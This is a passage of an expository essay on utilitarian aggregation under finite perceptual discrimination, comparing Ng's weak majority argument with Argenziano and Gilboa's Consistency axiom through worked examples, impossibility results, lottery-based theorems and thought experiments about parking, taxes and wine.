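The rest is repetition. Any two points on a threshold grid differ by a whole number of thresholds for each person, so we can get from one to the other by raising or lowering one person at a time by one threshold, and each step changes u₀ by δ₀. On the grid, therefore,

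u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ,

where c is a constant. Each person's weight is proportional to 1/threshold, so people who notice smaller differences on their own utility scale get more weight per point of utility.

For example, suppose person A has a threshold of 2 points and person B has a threshold of 0.5 points. A loses 4 points and B gains 2. The table shows the change step by step, with δ₀ = 1 and u₀ starting at 0.

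| Step | A's points | B's points | Sum of points | u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| A loses one threshold | 8 | 10 | 18 | −1 |
| A loses another | 6 | 10 | 16 | −2 |
| B gains two thresholds | 6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| B gains two more | 6 | 12 | 18 | +2 |

The sum of points falls by 2, but the sum measured in thresholds rises by 2, since −4/2 + 2/0.5 = −2 + 4. This rise exceeds δ₀, so the group prefers the final allocation. If we multiply B's utilities and threshold by ten, the sum of points rises by 16, but the sum in thresholds still rises by 2.

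If B had gained only three thresholds, u₀ would have ended at +1. That does not exceed δ₀, so the group would have been indifferent. Ng's group, by contrast, prefers any option with a higher sum. This difference brings Consistency into conflict with WMP, as the next section shows.

Consistency limits the group's sensitivity only for changes to a single person, so the group can also be more sensitive than its members when several of them change at once. If A and B each gain exactly one threshold, neither notices, but u₀ rises by 2 and the group prefers the change.

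### Between the grids

Every allocation lies on some grid, but the constant c can differ from one grid to another, so the theorem does not settle comparisons between grids. The wavy function from the previous section,

V₁ + V₂ + 0.05 sin(2πV₁) sin(2πV₂),

satisfies Consistency with a group threshold of 1. It always increases with each person's utility, and a gain of exactly one threshold raises it by exactly 1. The utilities (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0) have the same total, which is 0.97 above the total of (0, −0.47). But on the wavy function (0.25, 0.25) is 1.02 above (0, −0.47), and (0.5, 0) is only 0.97 above it. The group therefore prefers (0.25, 0.25) to (0, −0.47) but is indifferent between (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.47).

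As in Ng's theorem, a total lead of four thresholds is enough to decide a comparison for four people. Rounding each person's change down to a whole number of thresholds removes less than four thresholds in all, so at least one remains. If exactly one remains, the removed fractions take the group past its own threshold. For smaller leads between grids, the verdict can depend on how u₀ behaves inside a threshold.

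Ng closed this gap by assuming that W is quasi-concave or quasi-convex. Argenziano and Gilboa instead sketch a way to close it with more data. Lowering the detection rate from the usual 75% shrinks the thresholds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the threshold falls from 1.1 at 75% to 0.41 at 60% and 0.04 at 51%. Each rate has its own semiorder and its own grid. As the rate approaches 50%, the thresholds approach zero and the grids become so fine that they leave no gaps. Since u₀ always increases with each person's utility, it must then be a sum everywhere.

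The idea of using a whole family of semiorders comes from Fred Roberts. In *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency* (1969), he studied several conditions under which the preferences of different people, or of one person at different times, form a consistent family of semiorders, and found that almost all of these conditions are equivalent.

Argenziano and Gilboa say that their extension would need Consistency at every detection rate, and further axioms to connect the utility functions that represent a person's choices at different rates. They don't state these axioms, but for a single u₀ and a single utility function for each person to work at every rate, the axioms would at least have to ensure that everyone's thresholds shrink in the same proportion.

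Suppose A and B have thresholds of 2 and 0.5 points at a rate of 75%, as before, but both have a threshold of 0.2 at 60%. At 75%, A's loss of 4 points and B's gain of 2 add up to +2 thresholds. At 60%, A loses 20 thresholds and B gains 10, so the total is −10. The same change would have to raise u₀ according to the first total and lower it according to the second, so no single u₀ fits both. If both people follow the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own scale, this problem does not arise, because going from 75% to 60% multiplies both thresholds by about 0.37. Whether real people's thresholds shrink by the same factor is an empirical question.

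The extension also requires a lot of data. An experimenter needs about 9,600 repetitions of the same comparison to estimate a choice rate to within one percentage point, the precision needed to tell 51% from 50%.

### Does Consistency avoid counting?

Argenziano and Gilboa prefer Consistency to WMP partly because it does not require counting people or utility differences. Ng compared the two theorems in 2024 and argued that Consistency is much more demanding to apply than counting two sets of people, because one must make sure that everyone's bundle except one person's stays exactly the same. He adds that anyone who uses either theorem to judge a policy will have to count thresholds in the end.

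Both points are true, but neither answers the charge that WMP comes close to assuming a sum. A premise can be laborious to apply without containing the conclusion, and we would expect two theorems with the same conclusion to require the same sums afterwards. Argenziano and Gilboa have the stronger argument about addition, because Consistency concerns one person at a time and the sum appears only when we combine many single steps.

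The two premises are much closer on equal weights. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that Consistency implicitly compares people's thresholds, because the group's threshold for a change to any one person must match that person's own. The group has only one δ₀, so a threshold-sized change for A must count as much as one for B.

They also describe a variant in which this is explicit. The group has a weak order, and an anonymity condition replaces the indifference half. If the group is indifferent between two allocations, and we raise one person by exactly one threshold in the first and another person by exactly one threshold in the second, it must remain indifferent. Anyone who thinks that A's thresholds matter more than B's would reject this condition and should also reject Consistency, though the reason is harder to see at first reading.

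Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism and Ng calls his unweighted, but the weights reflect only a difference in units. Argenziano and Gilboa let each person's utility scale have its own threshold and then divide by it, so in the example above A's points get a weight of 1/2 and B's a weight of 2. Ng first chooses scales on which everyone's threshold is 1, which makes A's loss 2 and B's gain 4, and then adds them with equal weights. The total is +2 either way. Argenziano and Gilboa read Ng's comparison and agreed that it clarifies how the two results are related. The comparison leaves aside a difference in how the group treats a small lead, which comes from giving the group a semiorder and not from the weights.

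### Changes that affect only one person

The mathematics of Consistency does not require the bundles to belong to different people. Argenziano and Gilboa took the idea of their proof from Ariel Rubinstein's work on choices between risky options, and a similar theorem already appeared in Gilboa and Lapson's *Aggregation of Semiorders* (1990). Gilboa and Lapson gave the main result of that paper two interpretations, one about social choice and one about decisions under uncertainty. When they published it in a journal in 1995, they kept only the interpretation about uncertainty.

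In their 2016 version, Argenziano and Gilboa use a third interpretation to ask whether Consistency is too strong. If the parts of an allocation are the goods a single consumer buys, Consistency implies that her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good. This is not plausible, because the difference she notices in one good may depend on how much she has of another. A spoonful of sugar is easy to taste in a small cup of coffee and hard to taste in a large pot. They reply that people are not like goods in this respect, and that it is plausible and morally attractive to let each person's threshold depend on her own bundle alone.

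Ng mainly criticises this separation between people. He finds Consistency compelling, but only under two assumptions that he calls the "classical-private simplification". First, options differ only in what each person privately consumes, so public goods and things like the weather either don't exist or never change. Second, people care only about their own consumption. If your neighbour takes up smoking, your bundle stays the same but you may be worse off. If the group then follows the smoker's preference because nobody else's bundle has changed, it ignores any harm to you. Envy and altruism cause the same problem.

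Ng's repaired version, Consistency′, holds other people's utility levels exactly fixed instead of their bundles. The group must then share person i's preferences and her indifference, whatever else has changed. The smoking case is no longer a problem because your utility has fallen, so the condition does not apply. The proof still works with utility levels in place of bundles.

Ng acknowledges that with Consistency′ one can no longer make Argenziano and Gilboa's most distinctive claim, that ordinary consumer choices are enough to support a sum of utilities, because people don't buy things like the weather. Even for private goods, he thinks market data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so some experiments would be needed.

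Consistency′ also has a moral drawback, because it brings back Ng's assumption that only utilities matter. This hardly matters in Argenziano and Gilboa's economy, where options contain only bundles, but it does once options can differ in other ways. If person i gains two thresholds because somebody broke a promise, and everyone else's utility is unchanged, the group must approve. Ng sees no reason why a sum that is right for private goods should be wrong elsewhere, but a person who cares about promises has a reason that an economy of bundles leaves out.

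### When all raters judge the same answer

Consistency in its original form applies to changes that affect only one person, such as a shop selling one customer more bread. It therefore doesn't apply to a group of raters who compare the same two answers, because a company that replaces answer y with answer x replaces it for every rater who judges that prompt.

It could apply if a company chose a separate answer for each user. An allocation would then be a list of answers, one per user, and the company could change one user's answer without changing the others. Ranking the answers to a single prompt is a different problem.

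Consistency′ fits better because it requires only pairs of answers that differ in value for one rater and are exactly equal for the others. Such pairs probably exist, since one rater may care whether a recipe gives quantities in grams while the other three don't. But the proof needs such pairs for every rater, from every starting point and over any number of thresholds, and most improvements to an answer matter to several raters at once.

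Suppose raters 1 and 2 always value answers identically, and so do raters 3 and 4, but the two pairs disagree with each other. Then no two answers differ in value for only one rater. The group can rank answers by the sum, the minimum or the product of the utilities without violating Consistency′.

Raters may also fail Ng's condition that people care only about themselves. A rater who follows a company's guidelines judges which answer would serve some future user. If four raters have the same user in mind, their thresholds measure how finely each can judge that user's interest, and it's unclear why the rater who makes the finest distinctions should have the most weight. Being better informed might justify the extra weight on grounds of accuracy, but it has no bearing on whose interests count.

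The 2016 version also distinguishes two kinds of indifference. People may be unable to tell two options apart, as with cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar, or they may see the difference and consider the options equally good. A semiorder treats both as a gap below the threshold. Raters can read both answers and see which words differ, so many of their ties will be of the second kind.

Argenziano and Gilboa argue that it is difficult for people to inflate their own weight, because pretending to be less sensitive lowers it, and nobody can consistently choose between options that they can't tell apart. This is convincing for a blind tasting. But a rater who sees that two answers differ by a comma can claim every time to prefer the one with the comma. This would shrink the rater's measured threshold and raise the weight of the rater's other preferences. Argenziano and Gilboa mention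 a similar case, a healthy driver who claims that climbing two steps is a huge mental burden, and leave the problem open.

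## Dropping or combining the assumptions: counterexamples and impossibility results

Ng's theorem is false if weak Pareto replaces WMP. One counterexample is the rule that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off rater, which satisfies weak Pareto and is transitive, continuous and quasi-concave. With utilities again measured in thresholds, this rule ranks (3, 3, 2.5, 2.5) above (5, 5, 1, 1), although the first has the lower total, 11 compared with 12.

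Ng also assumes that W is differentiable, and the minimum has kinks where two raters are equally badly off. A smooth rule works just as well as a counterexample:

W = −(e^(−V₁) + e^(−V₂) + e^(−V₃) + e^(−V₄)).

This W rises whenever any rater gains, and it rises most when that rater is badly off. It is about −0.26 for the first option and −0.75 for the second, so it also ranks the options differently from the sum.

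Adding finite discrimination doesn't repair the argument from weak Pareto to a sum of utilities, because thresholds make weak Pareto weaker. It then applies only when everyone gains more than 1, rather than whenever everyone gains. Every rule that satisfies the original condition also satisfies the weaker one, but so do some rules that violate the original. For example, suppose a group ranks outcomes by adding up u + 0.5 sin(2πu) over its four members. This total rises whenever each member gains more than 1, as the weaker condition requires, but it falls from 3 to 1 when all four move from 0.25 to 0.75.

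In WMP, thresholds have the opposite effect. A rater who loses without noticing doesn't count as an opponent, so the group must approve some changes that leave half of its members worse off. With perfect discrimination, WMP would apply only if half the group gained and nobody lost anything, and the exponential rule above would satisfy it.

### How large a majority?

Weak Pareto and WMP both require the group to prefer x if at least a share q of its members notice a gain and nobody notices a loss. Weak Pareto sets q at 1, and WMP sets it at one half when the number of people is even. The calculation below, which is not taken from the literature, shows what other values of q allow.

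Take a rule that adds up the raters' gains and losses but doesn't count every threshold equally. Depending on who receives it and how well off they are, a threshold is worth between m and M to the group. If a share q of n raters gain more than 1 each, they contribute more than qnm. The others lose at most 1 each, which subtracts at most (1 − q)nM. The rule is therefore sure to approve the change if

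M/m ≤ q/(1 − q).

| Share that must notice a gain | How much more one threshold may count than another |
|---|---|
| one half | not at all |
| 51% | 1.04 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| two thirds | 2 times |
| three quarters | 3 times |
| everyone | no limit |

One half is the only value at which all thresholds must count equally. With fixed weights for each rater, this follows because any half of the group must weigh at least as much as the other half, which is possible only if the weights are equal.

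A two-thirds condition leaves room for concern about the worst off. For three raters, consider

W = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + the smallest of the three.

Let W be the sum of the three raters' utilities plus the smallest of the three. If two raters gain more than 1 each and the third loses at most 1, the sum rises by more than 1 and the smallest utility falls by at most 1, so W rises. But W is higher at (4, 4, 3.5) than at (5, 5, 2), 15 against 14, while the sum is lower, 11.5 against 12.

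So someone who gives priority to the badly off can keep that priority while accepting a condition that requires an unopposed majority of two thirds, but has to abandon it if the required share drops to one half. Ordinary moral intuition seems unlikely to separate the two conditions sharply enough to settle whether utilities should count equally. In Ng's favour, the conclusion weakens only gradually as the share rises above one half. If a company required 51 of 100 raters to notice an improvement, the bound in the table would allow one threshold to count at most about 4% more than another.

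The condition leads to contradictions if the required share of raters is below one half. If one rater in three is enough, three raters can take turns gaining 1.2 while the other two lose 0.9, as in the section on Ng's proof, and the group must approve every step. The table shows six steps.

| After step | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Who notices a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
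| 1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | rater 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 | rater 2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | rater 3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | rater 1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 | rater 2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | rater 3 |

At the end everyone is 1.2 worse off and prefers the start. The same happens for any share below one half. If a share q of the raters gain barely more than 1 at each step while the rest lose 1, and the raters take turns gaining, each rater's average change per step is about 2q − 1. This is negative, so after enough steps everyone is noticeably worse off.

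One half is therefore the lowest share that a group with transitive preferences can adopt, which makes WMP the most demanding consistent condition in the family. Someone who prefers the two-thirds version will still think that WMP demands too much.

In *The Utilitarian Criterion, Finite Sensibility, and the Weak majority Preference Principle*, Svensson (1985) compared different premises within Ng's model and found that the sum is the only possible ranking for very special choices of the value premise. Svensson also found that even then, people's "underlying preferences", meaning those they would have with perfect discrimination, must be cardinal. If these preferences give only an order, relabelling utilities within a threshold can change how the sum ranks options, as in the section on Ng's proof.

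Svensson also found that finite discrimination makes preferences approximately cardinal. Counting thresholds measures a gap to within about one threshold, which is a large error for a gap of two thresholds but only about 1% for a gap of a hundred.

Ng answered Svensson with a two-page response in the same volume of the journal. The economist Sadka had circulated a comment on the original theorem in 1976. In his 2024 comparison of the two theorems, Ng still calls WMP generally compelling and suggests that misunderstandings partly explain why the utilitarian results have been slow to gain acceptance.

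### Consistency against WMP

In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, the group has its own threshold, so it can be indifferent where WMP requires approval. Suppose person 1 gains 1.1 units of utility and person 2 loses 1.0 without noticing. WMP requires the group to approve, but the sum rises by only 0.1, below the group's threshold of 1.

One might hope that some rule other than this sum could satisfy both Consistency and WMP. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, shows that this hope fails even when the group's preferences need to meet only one of two mild requirements:

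- Interval-order property: if a beats b, b ties with c, and c beats d, then a beats d.
- Semi-transitivity: if a beats b, b beats c, and c ties with d, then a beats d.

Every weak order and every semiorder meets both requirements, so the result covers Ng's group as well as Argenziano and Gilboa's. Alexandrie assumes only that each individual has three bundles like the coffee drinker's cups, where the individual is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the first to the third.

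The proof for two people uses four allocations, with the three bundles worth 1.6, 0.8 and 0 thresholds to each person.

| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.6 | 0 | a beats b | WMP: from b to a, person 1 notices a gain and person 2 loses 0.8 unawares |
| b | 0 | 0.8 | b ties with c | Consistency: only person 2 changes, by 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 1.6 | c beats d | WMP: from d to c, person 2 notices a gain and person 1 loses 0.8 unawares |
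| d | 0.8 | 0 | d ties with a | Consistency: only person 1 changes, by 0.8 |

The first three comparisons and the interval-order property together imply that a beats d, which contradicts the fourth comparison. The totals of the four allocations are 1.6, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, so a leads both b and d by 0.8. This lead decides the comparison between a and b under WMP but has no effect on the comparison between a and d under Consistency.

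A similar chain rules out semi-transitive groups. By WMP, (1.6, 0.8) beats (0, 1.6), which beats (0.8, 0). By Consistency, (0.8, 0) ties with (0.8, 0.8). So (1.6, 0.8) must beat (0.8, 0.8), although they differ only in person 1's bundle, by 0.8, which person 1 doesn't notice.

Alexandrie extends the theorem to any finite number of people. With WMP as defined above, this extension also depends on how finely the options vary. Suppose four people can each have only 0, 0.8 or 1.6. A group that sums with a threshold of 1 then satisfies both Consistency and WMP, because two noticed gains of 1.6 against two losses of at most 0.8 leave a lead of at least 1.6, which exceeds the threshold.

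When bundles vary continuously, as in Argenziano and Gilboa's economy, the conflict returns for every even number of people. If half gain exactly one threshold and half lose exactly one, their theorem implies that u₀ stays the same. If the gains then increase by a small enough amount, continuity implies that u₀ rises by less than the group's threshold, so the group remains indifferent although half of its members now notice a gain.

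In a large group, this disagreement arises only over a narrow range of gains. If 500 people each gain 1.1 thresholds and another 500 each lose 1.0, the total rises by 50 thresholds and the summing group approves, as WMP requires. The group would remain indifferent only if the gains averaged at most 1.002 thresholds. So although the conflict matters a great deal for the logic of the two theorems, it might rarely affect a decision about a thousand people.

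Alexandrie's other theorem concerns Indifference Agglomeration. Under this condition, if the group is indifferent to a change in one person's bundle, and also to a subsequent change in another person's, it must be indifferent to the two changes together. The summing group violates this when two people each gain 0.9, since it is indifferent to either gain alone but not to the total of 1.8.

Again, no other rule avoids the problem. By Consistency, (1.6, 1.6) beats (0, 1.6), which beats (0, 0). Indifference Agglomeration implies that (0, 0) ties with (0.8, 0.8), because a gain of 0.8 for either person alone produces a tie. A semi-transitive group must then prefer (1.6, 1.6) to (0.8, 0.8), but Indifference Agglomeration implies that these two tie as well. Alexandrie proves the same conflict for groups that have the interval-order property.

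All three conditions follow from strong Pareto applied to what people notice, a principle that the one-cent transfers already refuted. Alexandrie's theorems show that Consistency is incompatible with each of the other two conditions, so splitting strong Pareto into these weaker conditions doesn't let us keep all three. The theorems don't threaten weak Pareto, because it is weaker than either Consistency or WMP when strict preference is transitive.

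### What each side could give up

The two routes to a sum end at different group preferences, and each of these violates at least one of the conditions.

| Condition | Any lead counts (Ng) | Lead must exceed 1 (Argenziano and Gilboa) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | satisfied | satisfied |
| Consistency, preference half | satisfied | satisfied |
| Consistency, indifference half | violated | satisfied |
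| WMP | satisfied | violated |
| Indifference Agglomeration | satisfied | violated |

Ng accepts both WMP and Consistency′, his own version of Consistency, but Alexandrie points out that the impossibility results cover Consistency′ too, so Ng has to give something up. He would lose least by dropping the indifference half of Consistency. His proof never uses it, and his own sum already violates it, because W rises if one person gains 0.5 and nobody else is affected. But without that half he can no longer present Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem as a second argument for his conclusion, because their derivation of the weights depends on it.

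Argenziano and Gilboa can easily give up WMP, since they had already criticised it. Giving up Indifference Agglomeration needs more explanation. Some philosophers think that a change in well-being has "to be noticeable to count for something", a suggestion Alexandrie quotes from Bergström. On that view, two unnoticed gains benefit nobody, and a group has no reason to prefer them. Argenziano and Gilboa's group does prefer them, so they can't defend their indifference half by saying that unnoticed changes are worthless. Their other explanation, that a small difference is too close to be worth worrying about, is compatible with small differences adding up.

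Another option is to use the variant of the theorem in which the group's preferences form a weak order and satisfy an anonymity condition. This avoids the conflict, but Alexandrie calls the condition very strong and doubts that it will appeal to anyone who isn't already a utilitarian.

One could also keep both conditions by applying them to different rankings. WMP would apply to an exact ranking by total utility, and Consistency would apply to a coarser ranking that counts only leads above one threshold. The sum satisfies both conditions in this form, and Ng's phrase "a just perceptible social preference" suggests something similar. But a group facing a lead of 0.5 still has to decide which ranking to act on.

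### Sums from lotteries

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does derive a sum from a Pareto condition, but it relies on assumptions about risk and doesn't use thresholds. The options include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two outcomes. Each member and the group rank lotteries by expected utility, so a fair toss between a and b has a value halfway between those of a and b. If the group also respects unanimity, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant.

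The proof assumes that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Its utility then depends only on theirs, so u₀ = F(u₁, …, uₙ) for some function F. A fair coin toss between two options gives each member, and the group, a utility halfway between those of the two options. So F at the midpoint of two sets of member utilities is the average of its values at those two sets, and other lotteries give the corresponding weighted averages. F is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

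A group that values each option by its minimum utility across raters violates either weak Pareto or expected utility. Suppose option a has utilities (1, 0) for two raters, b has (0, 1), and c has (0.4, 0.4) for certain. A fair toss between a and b has an expected utility of 0.5 for each rater, so both prefer the toss to c. If the group averages the minimum over outcomes, it values the toss at 0 and c at 0.4, which violates weak Pareto. If it instead takes the minimum of the raters' expected utilities, it values the toss at 0.5 and agrees with them, but this violates expected utility, under which the toss must be worth 0 because a and b are each worth 0.

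Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark (2024) explain that strong Pareto allows the weights to be positive, and that they are unique if the members' utilities can vary independently. But rescaling a rater's utilities and adjusting the weight to match leaves the ranking unchanged, so the weights are unique only relative to the chosen scales, for which the threshold approach at least proposes a unit.

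Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen and others have rejected the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Their reason, as Greaves (2017) summarises it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is that nothing in the theorem connects the utilities that describe choices between lotteries with well-being. Suppose two cautious people choose between lotteries as if their utility were the square root of their well-being. Well-being levels of (9, 1) and (4, 4) then both give a utility sum of 4, although total well-being is 10 in the first case and 8 in the second. A group that adds up utilities is indifferent between the two, so it favours equality of well-being.

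### When groups nearly respect unanimity

In Harsanyi's theorem everyone discriminates perfectly and the group never overrules unanimity. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks what happens if the group sometimes does, but only slightly. Set the group's utility at 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst. Nascimento's condition is that whenever every member finds x at least as good as y,

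u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε.

He proves that this holds exactly when u₀ stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant. If ε is 0.1, the group's utility is never more than 0.05 away from such a sum. The group must therefore rank two options in the order of their weighted sums if those sums differ by more than 0.1, but it can reverse that order if the difference is smaller.

The worst violation is the pair of options for which the group most strongly overrules its members. When there are finitely many outcomes, the distance from u₀ to the nearest weighted sum is half the difference in u₀ between those two options.

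One of Nascimento's examples, with three prizes, shows when the approximation is useful. The first rater wants the first prize to be as likely as possible, the second rater wants it to be as unlikely as possible, and both are indifferent between the second and third prizes. The group values the first prize at 0 and the third at 1. If it values the second at 0.9, it departs from the raters' indifference by 0.1, and its utility is within 0.05 of 0.9 times the second rater's utility plus a constant. If it values the second at 0, it departs from their indifference by 1, the full range of its utility, and a constant approximates its utility as well as any weighted sum of the raters' utilities does.

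That near-sum with a weight of 0.9 gives the first rater no weight. Nascimento shows that the corresponding approximate version of strong Pareto still doesn't guarantee everyone a positive weight. That guarantee requires a stricter condition on whole sequences of options.

We can use this theorem to put thresholds back into Harsanyi's setting, though the calculation is not among Nascimento's results. Suppose the raters have exact expected utilities but notice only differences above 1, and the group obeys weak Pareto for the differences they notice. Suppose also that for some options a and b, moving from b to a is worth at least D > 1 thresholds to every rater.

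Take any x and y such that no rater is worse off with x, even unnoticeably. Form one lottery that yields a with probability t and x otherwise, and another that yields b with probability t and y otherwise. Every rater gains at least tD from the first lottery compared with the second. As soon as t exceeds 1/D, all of them notice, and the group must prefer the first lottery. Since the group's utility for a lottery is an average, this requires

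(1 − t)(u₀(x) − u₀(y)) + t(u₀(a) − u₀(b)) > 0.

The difference between u₀(a) and u₀(b) is at most 1. Letting t shrink towards 1/D, we find that x can fall short of y by at most ε = 1/(D − 1), which is Nascimento's condition. If some change is worth 21 thresholds to every rater, ε is 0.05, and the group's utility lies within 0.025 of a weighted sum.

So weak Pareto and finite discrimination can lead to something close to a weighted sum if the group also maximises expected utility and the raters agree about some large improvement. The sum comes from the expected utility assumption, and the thresholds only make it less exact. All the weight could still go to a single rater. If the raters' interests are directly opposed, as in the example with three prizes, no change is an improvement for all of them, so weak Pareto never applies and the group can maximise any expected utility.

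## Thought experiments about equal thresholds

Thresholds might be comparable between people without deserving equal weight. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng treats comparability and equal weighting as separate steps. He notes that Harsanyi's theorem gives only a weighted sum. He adds that an anonymity axiom, which treats everyone's utility alike, would make the weights equal if the utilities were already in a common unit, and he describes finite sensibility as one way to get that unit.

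But anonymity doesn't determine which unit to use. Suppose Ann can distinguish 100 steps between the worst and best outcomes open to her, and Ben can distinguish 20. A change moves Ann up 10 steps and Ben down 4, so the total in thresholds rises by 6. If we stretch everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, Ann gains 0.1 and Ben loses 0.2, so the total falls. Both totals satisfy anonymity. Anyone who prefers the first needs a reason to think that a threshold matters equally for everyone.

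### Parking and taxes

In their 2016 version, Argenziano and Gilboa imagine two economics professors, Frank and Ted, who both want the only reserved parking space next to their building. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk. Ted agrees that Frank should have the space, but asks why they both teach students that such comparisons between people have no scientific basis.

Argenziano and Gilboa reply that thresholds provide the basis for comparing the two drivers. Frank probably notices every 100 metres he has to cross, and Ted may not. If the nearest alternative is 400 metres away, losing the space lowers Frank's utility by at least four thresholds and might lower Ted's by less than one. They don't propose to measure every driver's thresholds, since health and age could serve as proxies in practice.

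The case is good evidence that people can compare gains and losses, but weak evidence for equal weights, because Frank would still get the space if Ted's thresholds counted three times as much as Frank's. A rule that favours whoever is worse off would probably choose Frank too.

Taxation gives a similar result. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a starving person notices the bread that 10 cents can buy, while someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. Suppose that percentage is 2% of daily spending for everyone. Losing $100 then moves a person who spends $500 a day down about 11 thresholds, and a person who spends $200 a day down about 35. Taking the whole $100 from the richer person therefore minimizes the total number of thresholds lost.

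Now suppose that the poorer person notices only changes of 10%, perhaps because years of hardship have made small losses less noticeable. Losing $100 now lowers this person's utility by about 7 thresholds, while it still lowers the richer person's by 11. The same rule would now take almost all of the money from the poorer person. Argenziano and Gilboa see it as an advantage that moral judgments about tax can follow from facts about perception. But few people who support progressive taxes would change their minds because of a study of how well the poor notice changes in their spending.

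Ng would keep such comparisons out of most decisions. For a particular project, he would count a dollar equally whoever gains or loses it, and leave equality to taxes and subsidies. In his example, a project costs the poor $5 million and benefits the rich by $8 million. If the government also raises taxes on the rich by $7 million and subsidies to the poor by $6 million, both groups end up $1 million better off. Ng's approach reduces the number of decisions that depend on thresholds, but he acknowledges that someone still has to compare utilities to decide how progressive the tax system should be. The example with different sensitivities remains a problem for that decision.

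### People who discriminate more finely

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that counting thresholds equally would give more to people who discriminate more finely. Suppose Weber's law holds and two people share $300 a day, one of whom notices changes of 1% and the other changes of 2%. The total number of thresholds is highest when the first person gets about $200 and the second gets about $100.

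Whether this is unfair depends on why one of them notices more. If every change in spending affects that person's life twice as strongly, a utilitarian has a good reason for the unequal split. But if both people feel the same benefit from the same money, and one is just better at telling similar amounts apart, that person gets an extra $100 a day for perceiving more accurately, which is hard to justify.

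The two people's choices would look the same under either explanation. Frank's case doesn't help us decide between the explanations, because we already know that crossing a campus is harder for him. Edgeworth assumes that all just perceivable increments are equal, which rules out the second explanation.

A machine-written abstract of Ng and Singer's 1990 defence of *An Argument for Utilitarianism* lists differences in the capacity for enjoyment among the objections that a common unit can answer. A common unit does resolve doubts about whether such capacities can be compared. But Arrow's objection is to what the comparison would lead us to do, so it applies even if the comparison is possible.

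Argenziano and Gilboa raise a similar worry with two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur perceives many thresholds of difference between them, and a layperson doesn't. Maximizing the sum of utilities therefore means giving the better bottle to the connoisseur, which they admit strikes most of us as counter-intuitive "if not blatantly outrageous". They think we object because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and because the connoisseur may have learned to only because they were rich enough to drink it.

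Their answer is a model with two periods. A person who drinks w bottles of good wine in the first period gains A log(1 + w), where A is the person's sensitivity to good wine. In the second period that sensitivity rises to

A + B(1 − e^(−w)),

where B measures how much the person is able to learn. It can then be worth giving the layperson some good wine early on, even though the connoisseur would enjoy it more, because society will later have two people who benefit from it.

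The answer depends heavily on B. Suppose four good bottles arrive in each of two periods. The connoisseur has A = 2 and nothing left to learn, and the layperson starts with A = 0. If the connoisseur drinks all eight bottles, the total is 6.4. If the layperson has B = 3, giving the layperson two of the first four bottles and dividing the next four optimally raises the total to 7.3. If the layperson has B = 1, every plan that trains the layperson gives a total below 6.4, so maximizing the total leaves the layperson with no good wine.

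Argenziano and Gilboa note that more periods would strengthen the case for training. They also suggest that society might pay to introduce many children to an art form even if only some acquire a taste for it, since those who do may enjoy it for life.

This is a good reply for tastes that people can acquire, and it gives a utilitarian reason to spread education. But under it, the layperson's share is an investment, so someone who cannot learn gets nothing, whether or not past poverty is the cause. We might accept that for wine, but the same reasoning applies to income and pain relief. Arrow's objection therefore still holds wherever differences in sensitivity are permanent.

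### Taking a cent that nobody misses

The one-cent transfer between two people, which Argenziano and Gilboa call deceptive and Ng defends, looks less objectionable when we consider how poor the recipient would have to be to notice a cent. If everyone notices changes of 2%, a cent is worth about 2.5 thresholds to a person who lives on 20 cents a day, and about 0.005 to a person who spends $100. The transfer therefore raises the total by more than one threshold, so Argenziano and Gilboa's own group would also approve of it. Ng is right that they can't use this outcome as an objection to his view.

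The scheme that sounds most like a swindle takes a cent a day from each of a million people and gives one person $10,000 a day. If everyone starts out spending $100 a day, the donors lose about 5,000 thresholds in total and the recipient gains about 230. The scheme therefore lowers the sum of utilities, because the sum includes every donor's loss even though no donor notices it.

A person who would gladly have given the cent can still object to being deceived instead of asked. A sum of utilities reflects this objection only if being deceived lowers someone's utility.

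The secrecy also causes a problem for WMP. Argenziano and Gilboa's 2016 version describes a coffee drinker who wants as little sugar as possible but can't taste small differences. With a kitchen scale, she would consistently choose the cup with less. Similarly, a bank statement could show the donor that the cent is missing. If the donor then objects, somebody prefers the original situation, and WMP no longer requires the group to approve, even though the loss is the same size as before.

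Ng argues in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* that a person's welfare should count instead of their preferences when the two differ because of ignorance. By that standard, the transfer is justified because the recipient gains more than the donor loses, not because the donor fails to object. But WMP was meant to justify comparing the sizes of gains and losses in the first place. Ng's defence of the outcome therefore succeeds, but it makes WMP less convincing as an independent starting point.

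### Can an unnoticed change matter?

Torbjörn Tännsjö, a philosopher who defends hedonistic utilitarianism, allows that well-being can change by less than a person can notice. He disagrees with Lars Bergström's suggestion that only noticeable changes count.

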